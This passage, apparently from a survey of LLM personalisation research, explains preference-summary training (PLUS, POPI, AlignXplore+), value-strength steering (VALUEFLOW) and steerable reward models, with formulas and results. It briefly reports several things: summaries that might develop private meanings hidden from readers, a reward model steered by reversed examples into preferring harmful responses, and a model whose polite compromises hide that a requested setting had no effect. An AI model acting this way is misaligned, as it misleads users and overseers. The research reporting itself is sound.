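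Another experiment provides better evidence because it used people's actual choices. Nam and colleagues showed GPT-4o two responses from PRISM and asked which one the user had preferred. For unseen users, a PLUS summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. For known users discussing controversial subjects, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 73.0%. The summaries can therefore help a model that was not involved in training the summariser. But the newer GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 74.4% of unseen users' choices with or without a summary.

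Kirk and colleagues asked people to judge personalised responses, though not with PLUS. They gave Llama models either demographic facts about the participant or those facts plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's earlier PRISM data. Participants rated the personalised models 3.6 points lower on average than a generic one, largely because the answers were shorter. The models with written profiles averaged 59 out of 100, better than those with only demographic facts and roughly level with the generic model.

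The researchers also fine-tuned a pooled model on everyone's PRISM choices and another model with a user vector for each participant. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the generic one, and the individual vectors added only another 1.5 points. Most of the benefit came from preferences participants shared, so any kind of personal profile has little room to improve responses for these users.

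## Training summaries to guide what a model writes

PLUS rewards a summary for helping a reward model rank two finished responses. Researchers can also train the summariser on how well its text guides the generator, the model that writes the chatbot's responses. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a summariser and a generator that all users share, and the generator reads the user's profile with each request. In the main experiments, both models started as Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model from Meta.

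### Putting the summary into the loss

POPI uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator tries to earn a high score r while staying close to its original version, π_ref. The generator that does this best has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

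Here x is the request, y is a response, β sets how strongly the penalty holds the generator back, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO solves this equation for r:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every generator therefore implies a set of scores. A response scores well if the generator is more likely to write it than the original was. Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

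Training a separate generator for every user would cost too much. Chen and colleagues instead add the summary, z, to the input of a shared one. If the user preferred A to B, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(A | x, z) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x, z) / π_ref(B | x)])

Suppose a child asks how a thermostat works and prefers a simple explanation, A, to a technical one, B. With β at 0.1, a profile specifying simple definitions might raise the log probability of A by 10 and lower that of B by 5. The score difference is then 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the predicted probability that the child prefers A is 82% and the loss is 0.20. A profile specifying "clear and helpful answers" might raise both log probabilities by 3. The score difference is then 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as with no profile.

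### Summariser first, generator second

In the first stage of training, the generator stays frozen in its original form. The summariser writes several profiles for the same user, and the reward for each is the negative of the loss above. Training makes the profiles that score above the group's average more likely, so it doesn't need a critic like the one in PLUS. Since the generator can't change, a profile can get a higher reward only by moving an ordinary chat model towards the response the user preferred.

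In the optional second stage, developers freeze the summariser instead of the generator and train the generator on the summariser's profiles with the same loss. They can stop after the first stage if they can't change the generator because another company runs it.

The first stage also penalises the summariser for moving away from its original version, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' word probabilities. This penalty is meant to stabilise training and keep the summaries readable.

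Chen and colleagues show that the average loss splits into three parts:

loss = KL(true choice probabilities ‖ generator's) + H(choice | x) − I(choice; z | x)

The first part is the generator's error in predicting choices from the summary. H is the uncertainty about the choice given only the request, and training can't change it. I is how much the summary reduces that uncertainty. Suppose users split evenly, so H is 0.69, and I is 0.40. A generator with an error of 0.10 has a loss of 0.10 + 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.39. A generator with no error would have a loss of 0.29, the lowest possible with these summaries.

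This resembles the measure of usable information that Sorensen and colleagues applied to value profiles. It also reveals a weakness of the first stage, where the summariser can reduce the loss either by including more information or by choosing words that the frozen generator handles well. The loss doesn't reward it for keeping a detail that this generator can't use, even if a better generator could.

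### Explanations for a child or an expert

ELIX is a dataset of science questions with five kinds of simulated user, from an elementary school child to an expert. The summariser gets four of a user's past choices. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, which is how often the generator's implied score was higher for the response the user preferred. They also measured win rate, which is how often GPT-4o, after reading the user's true description, judged the personalised response a better fit than the original generator's default response. A generator that ignores the user gets 50% on both.

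| Information about the user | Tokens | Accuracy, frozen generator | Accuracy, tuned generator | Win rate, frozen generator | Win rate, tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | 3,175 | 56.1% | 73.9% | 49.3% | 56.1% |
| Untrained summary | 536 | 55.6% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| POPI summary | 52 | 71.5% | 80.1% | 63.8% | 64.0% |

The POPI summaries were about one-sixtieth the length of the raw examples and worked better with both generators. Tuning the generator raised accuracy by almost nine points but left the win rate unchanged. So a generator can get better at telling a user's preferred response from the rejected one without writing responses that suit the user better.

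Brevity doesn't explain the result. When told to be brief, the untrained summariser wrote summaries of 79 tokens, but accuracy was still only 55.8%.

Training changed the wording of the summaries a great deal. Before training, the summary for one child got the preference backwards, describing a taste for "formal and structured language". After training, the summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", and the generator followed it, describing a thermostat as "a special helper that keeps our house at a comfy temperature".

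Some of the trained text makes less sense. In a summary for a preteen, responses should have basic technical accuracy but also "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". In the response to that user, the thermostat wrongly turns on the heating when the room is too warm. GPT-4o judged how well responses fit the user, so a response with a mistake like this would not necessarily lose the comparison.

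The researchers checked that the summaries hadn't turned into a code of strange strings. Common English words made up 99.8% of the text, slightly more than in a standard collection of published English. This rules out gibberish, but common words can also take on private meanings, which a word count can't detect.

Wu and colleagues had to reward RLPF's summaries for being short, whereas POPI's shrank from about 500 tokens to 52 without any such reward. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because text that doesn't help to predict choices earns no reward, while a penalty discourages departures from the original model. However, halving the penalty gave summaries of 198 tokens, and making it two and a half times as strong gave 132, so 52 tokens is the best case for length rather than typical. Accuracy changed by less than three points across these settings.

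ELIX is also an easy test of inference. The same five types of user appear in training and testing, so the summariser only has to identify each user's type. Even so, the published summaries for a college student and an expert are nearly the same.

### Giving the summaries to other models

An advantage of text is that any language model can read it. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models, all frozen, and compared each model's personalised responses with its own default ones. The average win rates were:

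| Dataset | Raw examples | Untrained summary | POPI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 63.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |
| Review | 62.9% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Roleplay | 43.0% | 47.6% | 52.6% |

In Review, users differ in whether they like positive reviews of films and songs, and in how concise they want them. POPI's summaries beat raw examples there on all eight models. On ELIX, they also beat summaries by an untrained Llama model with 90 billion parameters, 30 times the size of POPI's summariser. The Llama summaries averaged 64.0%.

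Summaries helped weak models more than strong ones, a difference the averages don't show. On ELIX, raw examples reduced the smallest Llama model's win rate to 27%, while a POPI summary raised it to 63%. But DeepSeek-R1 did better with raw examples (79%) than with a summary (71%), and Claude 4 Sonnet did about equally well with either. A summary is less useful to a model that can work out a preference from four examples.

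Roleplay is the hardest of the three datasets. It has more than 1,500 detailed personas, and the summariser gets eight choices on scattered topics. With POPI's summaries, Claude 4 Sonnet won only 37.6% of comparisons against its own default responses, so personalisation made it worse. With raw examples, it won only 14.0%. The two Mistral models did better with raw examples or untrained summaries than with POPI's summaries.

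One of the Roleplay personas is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability and enjoys dark satire. POPI's summary for him begins, "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", which describes a chatbot and includes nothing about the engineer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. When a user's choices reveal little, no summary earns much reward, and the penalty pulls the text towards what the original chat model tends to write.

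Even so, tuning the generator on Roleplay brought POPI's win rate to 70.1%, compared with 38.7% for raw examples. If many of the summaries are as empty as the engineer's, much of this gain must have come from the generator learning preferences that the users share. Tuning a generator on the same choices with no information about the user would have shown how much, but the comparison doesn't include one. Kirk and colleagues included such a model in their study of real PRISM participants, and it accounted for most of the improvement.

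### Where the tuned generator did better with raw examples

AlignX is closer to real use because its users come from Reddit and the data about them mixes demographic facts, posts and past choices. With an untuned generator, POPI's summaries gave 54.6% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the raw data. With a tuned generator, the raw data did better, reaching 74.6% compared with 71.1% for the summaries, but it took up 1,403 tokens and the summaries only 152.

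Results also depended on the summariser's input. With only demographic facts, POPI with a tuned generator reached 90.4%. Raw facts did slightly better, at 92.5%, and were shorter than the summaries. POPI is supposed to infer preferences from choices, but with only past choices it reached 52.5%, barely above chance, while raw examples reached 56.0%.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the order of training is at fault. The summariser was trained with an untuned generator, so it may have learned to drop details that a tuned generator could have used. If so, the obvious remedy is to retrain the summariser with the tuned generator, then tune the generator again.

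### Why repeated rounds helped PLUS but not POPI

The researchers tried this on ELIX with smaller models of one billion parameters. With the tuned generator, accuracy was 79.4% after repeated rounds and 80.2% after the usual two stages, so there was no gain. But the summaries grew from 223 tokens to about 2,048. With these long summaries, the untuned generator had a win rate of 17.0%, compared with 52.5% for summaries from two-stage training. The summariser and generator had adapted to each other, so the summaries no longer worked for a model outside the pair.

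PLUS needed joint training because its small reward model couldn't use a profile at the start of training. POPI probably doesn't need it because its generator is a chat model that already follows written instructions, so the effect of a summary on its output is informative from the first step.

Summary length may also matter. PLUS asked for fewer than 50 words on most tasks, so its summaries had little room to grow as POPI's did, and GPT-4o could still use them. Chen and colleagues propose repeated training with limits on how far the two models can adapt to each other. They haven't tested this, and it would be more useful on other datasets than on ELIX, where two stages already worked well.

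### Summaries that grow with the user

POPI treats preferences as stable and infers them once. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* is about summaries that a company could update as new data arrives and pass from one application to another. Its summariser, AlignXplore+, started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The training data covers news clicks, book purchases and the Reddit preferences in AlignX.

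Before reinforcement learning, AlignXplore+ learns from about 540,000 example summaries. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produces them in four steps:

1. The researchers take part of a person's history and up to five of the person's later choices.
2. For each later choice, Qwen3-32B writes a summary of whatever in the history bears on it. The model sees the two options but not which one the person picked.
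3. Qwen3-32B tries to predict each choice from its summary. The researchers discard summaries that lead to a wrong prediction, and drop the person if fewer than three remain.
4. Qwen3-32B merges the remaining summaries into one. The researchers keep it if it predicts at least 80% of the choices they use to check it.

Asking for a general summary straight away tended to produce one that was vague or fixed on a single interest, so the researchers merged several specific summaries to get broader coverage. But they used only later choices that a small trained model could already predict with at least 90% confidence, so the examples favour people's more predictable preferences.

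In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward r is the probability that another language model gives to the person's actual choice after reading the summary. An early summary also has to be a good basis for later ones. The summariser therefore writes a first summary from the early history, then several updates from that summary and the next part of the history. The first summary's total reward is

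R(first) = r(first) + γ · average r(updates)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the first summary earns 0.70, its updates average 0.80 and γ is 0.5, the total is 1.10. Removing the second term cost 2.6 points on AlignX when the summariser had to update, but only 1.4 when it read the whole history at once.

Updating a summary saves computation because the summariser doesn't have to reread old data, but it loses some accuracy. Across nine benchmarks, AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1% when it read the whole history at once and 73.2% when it read it in two halves. The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 72.1% and 71.2%, so training added three points with the full history and two with the halves.

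One user's history, which the researchers publish in full, shows how an update can go wrong. The user belonged to a Reddit forum for supporters of Hillary Clinton. Two of the first eight comments the user preferred were jokes, one about a Trump campaign page that gave the date of a vote as "February 23th". AlignXplore+ interpreted this as an interest in campaign details, and its first summary describes the user as avoiding humour. The second half of the history contained several jokes that the user had rejected. The updated summary describes a "strong aversion" to light commentary and adds that the user "consistently rejects" humour. The two jokes that contradict this were no longer in the summariser's input.

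The researchers criticise an older summariser for making the same claim about this user, but don't mention that their own made it too. When AlignXplore+ was given all 16 preferred comments at once, without the rejected ones, it wrote nearly the opposite, that the user was comfortable with "sharp, sarcastic criticism" of Trump. Whether a chatbot joked with this user would therefore depend on how the summariser had received the data.

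*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2026) refines a single profile after each turn of a conversation. More frequent updates bring a profile up to date sooner, but they also give a summariser more chances to build on an early mistake, unless it keeps some of the original evidence.

### What carried over between models and tasks

AlignXplore+'s summaries also worked with other models. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model, predicted choices better from the summaries than from the raw history on seven of eight benchmarks. On AlignX, its accuracy rose from 53.0% to 73.9%. The exception was the film benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.0%, presumably because a short text can't list every film a person liked.

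GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, did better with the raw history on five of the eight. Similarly, in POPI's results on ELIX, the models that gained least from a trained summary were among the most capable. The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so a summary's advantage in accuracy over raw examples has probably shrunk, though summaries are still shorter.

Carrying a summary from one task to another was harder. The researchers had no data on the same people in two settings, so they matched news readers with Reddit users and treated each of the 1,000 pairs with the most similar histories as one person. The trained model's summaries of Reddit histories predicted the news readers' clicks with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the untrained model's summaries. Its summaries of news clicks predicted the Reddit users' preferences with 51.1% accuracy, barely better than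 guessing. The researchers say news clicks contain too little information to predict preferences in conversation.

The 74.9% is hard to interpret because summaries of readers' own histories reached only 71.4% on the full news benchmark. The test sets differ, but a description of a stranger shouldn't do better than a description of the reader. Some of the accuracy may come from interests that most news readers share. Giving each reader the summary of a randomly chosen Reddit user could test this.

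Many applications record what people chose but not what they passed over. Without rejected items in the histories, AlignXplore+'s accuracy on AlignX dropped from 75.0% to 63.8%, still above the untrained model's 58.4%. PLUS's performance barely dropped in a similar test, but its simulated users followed simple rules that a model could infer from their chosen responses alone.

A summary that moves between companies also carries personal information. Chen and colleagues note that readable text exposes a person's preferences to whoever runs the generator, while a user vector would be opaque to them. But the user can also read the text, and can delete sensitive lines before sending the summary.

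### One summary for everything or one for each request

A general summary has to cover requests the user hasn't made yet. The alternative is to show the summariser the current request and have it write only what is relevant. If the user asks for a recipe, the summary then describes their tastes in food and leaves out their coding preferences.

Chen and colleagues trained both kinds on ELIX:

| POPI summary | Tokens | Accuracy, frozen generator | Accuracy, tuned generator | Win rate, frozen generator | Win rate, tuned generator |
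|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each user | 52 | 71.5% | 80.1% | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| One for each request | 111 | 71.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 65.4% |

The differences are within the margin of error. With the eight other models, the average win rate rose only from 70.8% to 72.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stable preferences account for most of the benefit of personalisation. On ELIX, though, this is true by design, because a simulated child wants a child's explanation whatever the question. Summaries for each request should help most when a person's preferences vary between requests, such as wanting sources for medical questions but not for poems, and ELIX has no such users.

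When the summariser was untrained, summaries written for each request had a lower win rate than general ones (43.3% against 47.4%). Giving it the request evidently didn't help it pick out what mattered.

Some methods combine the two. AlignXplore+ learns from summaries that each address one choice, but merges them before use. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a universal profile, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes from a person's whole history, and then refines it for each of 13 tasks, such as predicting a product rating or writing a review. The paper compares this with using the same unrefined profile for every task. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) tries to keep one profile general by training the summariser without labels from any particular task, on the reasoning that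 a summariser rewarded for one task will learn to write for that task alone.

Summaries written for each request are harder for the user to supervise than a fixed profile. Anyone can read a 50-token profile once and correct it, and the correction applies from then on. With a new summary each time, the user would have to check each one before the response appears, or correct the underlying data and hope that later summaries reflect the change.

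## Setting how strongly each value counts

A profile that only lists honesty and kindness doesn't specify how much each should count. Imagine a user who shares a weak short story and asks for an opinion. If they value honesty strongly and kindness slightly, they want to hear about the flat ending first, but if the strengths are reversed, they want encouragement and one gentle suggestion. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that alignment methods often treat values as independent and equally important, whereas theories such as Schwartz's give them different priorities.

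*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scale for how strongly a text expresses a value, from −10 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. It also tests whether language models can express a value at a requested strength.

### Sorting texts into four hierarchies

Kim and colleagues sorted short texts from six datasets, such as "Stealing bread to save a starving child", under four theories. Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory come from psychology. The latter traces moral judgements to a few intuitive concerns, such as care and loyalty. The other two are the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven duties and a classification of human rights into three generations. The hierarchies differ in depth, from Ross's flat list to Schwartz's nested values, where self-transcendence contains benevolence, which contains caring.

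Seven language models sort each text down a hierarchy, each voting for one branch at every level. A branch wins if it gets at least five votes or leads by at least two, so a 4–2–1 vote is decisive but a 3–3–1 vote isn't. If no branch wins, the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people decide any cases that remain unresolved. The models also vote on whether the text supports or opposes the value.

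The researchers used these labels to train HIVES, an embedding model that converts a text into a list of numbers. For a text i and another text j that shares its branch and direction, the loss is

−log [exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ia)], summed over all other texts a in the batch

where s is the similarity between two texts' numbers. Training brings i closer to j than to unrelated texts. The researchers average this loss over the levels of the hierarchy. Two texts about caring count as a match at all three levels, but a text about caring and one about dependability match only at the upper two, so they end up somewhat further apart.

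A second stage of training connects the theories through 274 shared situations, such as "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions". In tests, the model's similarity scores matched the hierarchies over 20% more accurately than those of two other embedding models. The model has evidently learned the hierarchies, but this is not evidence that people's values are organised that way.

### Why ranking replaced rating

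The obvious way to measure strength is to ask a language model for a number, but different models can give very different numbers. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report ratings from five models of how strongly "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" supports benevolence: −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10.

The researchers had models compare texts instead. For each of 32 values, they collected 10,000 texts and repeatedly asked the models which of two texts supported the value more. They converted the answers to scores with the Plackett–Luce model, which is the same as the Bradley–Terry model when comparing pairs.

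In this example with invented numbers, text A describes rescuing a stranger, B describes taking the bus, and C describes ignoring someone who has fallen. On benevolence, A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, B beats C in 30 of 40, and A beats C in 36 of 40. Winning 30 of 40 means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a score difference of log 3, or 1.10. Scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 therefore fit the first two results, and they also fit the third because a difference of 2.20 gives odds of 9 to 1. The last step centres the scores and scales them so that the most extreme is 10 or −10, which gives 10, 0 and −10.

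To score a new response, R, a judge model ranks it among texts from the database, whose scores stay fixed. Suppose the order is A, R, B, C. If R's score is r, the probability of this ranking is

[e^1.10 / (e^1.10 + e^r + 1 + e^−1.10)] × [e^r / (e^r + 1 + e^−1.10)] × [1 / (1 + e^−1.10)]

R would probably have beaten A if r were very high, and lost to B if r were very low. The probability of the observed ranking is highest at r = 0.88, which is about 8 on the final scale. In the experiments, the judge ranked each response three times among five database texts.

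Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on Schwartz's values:

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between models (support or oppose) | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |
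| Agreement with human labels on which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The stretching step may account for some of the drop in variance, because it leaves most texts near the middle of the scale. But it can't explain why agreement with human labels also rose. The scores are still very uncertain, since a sign flip means that models disagree about whether a text supports or opposes the value.

Twenty-five people also checked the database. Its scores differed from their ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly. When people chose the stronger of two texts, they agreed with the database 85.3% of the time. Most disagreements involved texts with similar scores.

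### Asking for more or less of a value

The steering experiments used ten models and 500 questions, such as whether to give up a personal luxury to donate a large sum to charity. The prompt told the model to answer as a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something, such as the welfare of people close to them. In another version, the model had to infer the value and its strength from three texts in the database. The researchers measured how far the score moved from the model's default answer.

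Models raised values much more readily than they lowered them. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted least, especially when prompted to reject benevolence. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Mistral and gpt-oss raised values clearly and lowered them moderately. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most in both directions. Using example texts instead of a description kept the models in the same order but made the extremes milder.

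How much scores changed on request also depended on the value. Scores for conformity barely changed in either direction. Those for hedonism and most rights rose on request but hardly fell. Security scores mostly fell, because default answers already scored high on security and had little room to rise. A user who writes "strongly values security" may therefore see almost no change, even if the model has interpreted the request correctly.

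The prompt for the charity question described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. In the published answers, Gemini kept the luxury, as requested, but the other models missed the target in different ways. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, Qwen3 gave it to charity after some contorted reasoning, and Claude declined to play the role.

Refusals became more common as the requests became more negative, and peaked at "strongly rejects". Claude and gpt-oss refused relatively often, while Grok-4 rarely did. Phi-4 seldom refused on benevolence and universalism, but it hardly changed its answers. This is arguably worse for a user than a refusal, because the user can't tell from a polite compromise that the setting had no effect.

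Settings also weaken over a long conversation. The researchers set benevolence to strongly positive or strongly negative at the start of 100-question conversations and didn't repeat the setting. Both effects gradually faded towards neutral.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But words like "slightly" have no fixed size, which is a problem for any model. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, studied this with a simpler task, in which models rewrote texts to be, for example, "slightly more formal" or "much longer". Fixed rules measured the results, so no judge model was involved. They separated two kinds of error:

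miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

side effects = change in other directions / size of the total change

Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.4, but the model raises it by 0.3 and also makes the text 0.3 harder to read. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and side effects are 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. In the experiments, miscalibration fell from 0.67 for a small Llama model to 0.46 for a large one. But median side effects were 0.72 even for the best Llama model, so the unrequested change was typically about as large as the change along the requested direction. Kim and colleagues' single-value results cover only the requested value, so they could miss such changes.

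### Several values at once

Real profiles contain more than one value. When Kim and colleagues requested two similar values together, the effects roughly added up, and swapping "strongly" and "slightly" shifted the balance as expected. When the two values were opposed, one usually dominated. For example, when models were asked to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one score dropped markedly while the other fell less or rose slightly.

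With five values, the researchers requested one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2. The value at +2 largely determined the answer, and the negative ones mostly moved towards neutral instead of reversing. In one example, the person strongly values pleasure, weakly values achievement and power, weakly rejects independence and strongly rejects novelty. All six published answers to the charity question keep the luxury, as the line about pleasure alone would suggest. In a weighted sum of principle scores, several small weights can together outweigh a large one. In these prompts they rarely did, so a profile with one strong value and several slight ones may work much like a profile with a single value.

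The hierarchy offers a partial remedy when a model resists a broad value. Kim and colleagues tried requesting two narrower or neighbouring values in its place:

| Target | Values requested instead | Reject: direct | Reject: combined | Support: direct | Support: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Following rules, not upsetting others | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
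| Face (public image) | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

When the model was told to reject conformity, its answers still supported it, with an average score of 4.7. Naming conformity's two components lowered the score to −1.7. The method did worse for humility, but the values named there, conformity and benevolence, are related to humility rather than parts of it. Four values are too few for a firm conclusion, but the conformity result suggests that specific wording can work where a general label fails.

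Another approach is to leave out values that have no bearing on the request. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* describes a selection rule that multiplies two numbers:

s = u · r

A value's score for a request is s = u × r, where u is how far the value stands above or below the user's own average and r is its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a user asks about taking a promotion far from home. Tradition is their strongest value (u = 1.5), but it is irrelevant to this request (r = 0), so its score is 0. Benevolence scores 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 and achievement scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the prompt lists those two. It can also list relevant values that the user cares little about, marked as ones to play down.

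The rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values expressed in the response was 0.13 without a profile, 0.29 when the prompt labelled the priority of all 19 values, and 0.37 when it labelled only a few values selected as relevant. Combining this selective prompt with a small fine-tuned add-on to the model for each value raised the correlation to 0.52. Power and achievement were among the hardest values to strengthen, perhaps because chatbots tend to give caring and cautious answers by default.

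A language model made these measurements. When people rated the responses, the selective prompt raised their scores for the targeted values by only 0.19 points on a 1-to-6 scale, so readers may barely notice the difference.

### Predicting survey answers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether strengths could help predict how 22 demographic groups answered OpinionQA. They built each group's profile from 5% of the data. If 70% of a group chose an answer that scores 6 on security and 30% chose one that scores −2, the average is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. They multiplied this average by the answers' relevance to security, as measured by HIVES, and averaged the results over all the questions. They then put the profile in a prompt and had a model predict the group's most common answer to each question.

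Compared with a prompt that only named the group, profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The largest gain was for Phi-4 on religious groups, from 44.5% to 57.4%. But accuracy fell in seven of the 24 combinations of model and group type, including drops of three to four points on regional groups for both Phi-4 and GLM-4.

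The comparison also favours the profiles because they contain information from the groups' actual answers, while the other prompt contains only a name. A fairer test would have added some of those answers directly to the other prompt. The experiment tests predictions of what most people in a group think, so it can't show how well such a profile captures one person.

### Numbers with names

VALUEFLOW uses a list of numbers for control, like the numeric methods that text profiles were meant to replace. But each number has a defined meaning, as in AlignX, so a user who sees power at −1 can still object to it.

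The numbers are less precise than they look. A request can use only four strengths, which reach the model as phrases such as "slightly values", so their effect depends on how the model interprets those phrases. Kim and colleagues also fit a separate scale for each value's measured scores, so a 6 on benevolence and a 6 on achievement aren't equal amounts. The scores can show that one response is kinder than another, but not how much kindness is worth a given amount of honesty, which was the original problem with the short story.

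Like fixed weights on principles, a single number per value can't adapt to context. Kim and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for a scale that is stable and easy to read. The 32 values come from theories of morality and motivation, so none of them covers a preference for short answers or jokes.

### Setting strength with examples

A reward model can also be adjusted with examples instead of named values. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained one that takes example preference pairs as input along with the response to be scored. Changing the examples changes the scores without further training.

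For each response, the model outputs a utility, u, and a confidence, s. For a pair A and B, these give

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

where softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), which is always positive. The first formula is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred. The second measures how much evidence there is for it. Together they define a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all probabilities from 0 to 1. If μ is 80% and τ is 5, the standard deviation is 16 percentage points. If τ is 50, it is only 6.

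Training rewards the model for favouring the chosen response but penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally plausible. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. With the researchers' preferred setting, the loss for a single pair is lowest when

μ = (1 + 10N) / (2 + 10N)

This stopping point is 92% with one example and 99% with 16. An ordinary reward model has none, because it can always reduce its loss on a pair by moving closer to 100%.

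To test whether examples could set the strength of a preference, the researchers reversed the labels on a share of them. If they reversed 30% of the examples, the model should ideally follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. On moral dilemmas, the average error was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. In a separate test on safety with 32 examples, the error was 10 points with the penalty and 25 without it.

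Wang, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that small reward models mostly ignored which of a user's past responses was labelled "chosen". Training on the right kind of input evidently helps. When Hong and colleagues gave examples to two ordinary reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test, fell from 70.2% to 67.8% for one and from 68.2% to 64.9% for the other. Their own model improved from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64 examples. That is only slightly better than the best ordinary model without examples, so the benefit is flexibility more than accuracy.

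Mixing examples can also balance two aims. As Hong and colleagues raised the share of examples favouring helpful answers, the model became better at recognising when a chatbot should respond and worse at recognising when it should refuse. This gives finer control than VALUEFLOW's four phrases, and the examples can convey preferences that nobody has named. But the share of examples determines how often the model follows each preference, not how much a person cares about it. Someone who mildly prefers caution in every answer differs from someone who insists on it in a third of them. Hong and colleagues tested broad standards such as safety, not individual users' choices.

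A user also can't read what the model has inferred from 64 pairs, or correct it by changing a word. The flexibility creates a safety risk too, because the model learned to prefer harmful or dishonest responses with up to 89% accuracy when the examples were reversed. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend restricting who can supply examples and keeping safety filters in place whatever preferences the model infers.

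## Letting people write and correct their own profile

A viewer who picks an action comedy over a slow historical drama may have wanted jokes, car chases or just a shorter film, and another 20 choices may not reveal which. But if the model writes out its guess, the viewer can correct it in a few seconds.

### Why choices leave the reasons open

Two options usually differ in many ways at once. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, represent each option by an embedding of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary preference model gives each number a weight, and the difference between two options' scores is

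θ · (φ(A) − φ(B))

where φ is an option's embedding and θ is the person's list of weights. Twenty choices put at most 20 constraints on 4,096 weights. There are therefore at least 4,076 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the score difference on any of the 20 pairs. All these versions fit the data equally well, but they make different predictions about new pairs.

People seldom have this problem with each other because they have background knowledge that the Bradley–Terry formula lacks. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, for example, we assume that small classes influenced the choice, not alphabetical order.

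Collecting more choices doesn't always help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes simulated tasks in which reward models learned from 52,326 preference pairs and predicted held-out pairs accurately. Agents trained on these rewards still performed very badly under the true reward, because the models relied on features that were only correlated with the right ones. A model can therefore predict someone's choices accurately and still be wrong about their reasons.

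People also don't always choose what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags, but the pantry replaces them with larger and larger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner wants to eat less. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they go wrong in pursuing it, even if we choose the simplest explanation. Someone has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

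An obvious way to get more information is to ask the person. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people which features mattered to a choice, and treats the features they mention as a clue to what is relevant. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead names the feature a robot is unsure about before people compare its movements. Both need a list of features to ask about, and *From Weights to Words* offers a way to produce one automatically.

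### From reasons to named dimensions

The method starts with a collection of options from one domain, such as films or responses to moral dilemmas. It has five stages:

1. An algorithm samples 100 pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones.
2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, writes five reasons for choosing each option, or 1,000 reasons in all.
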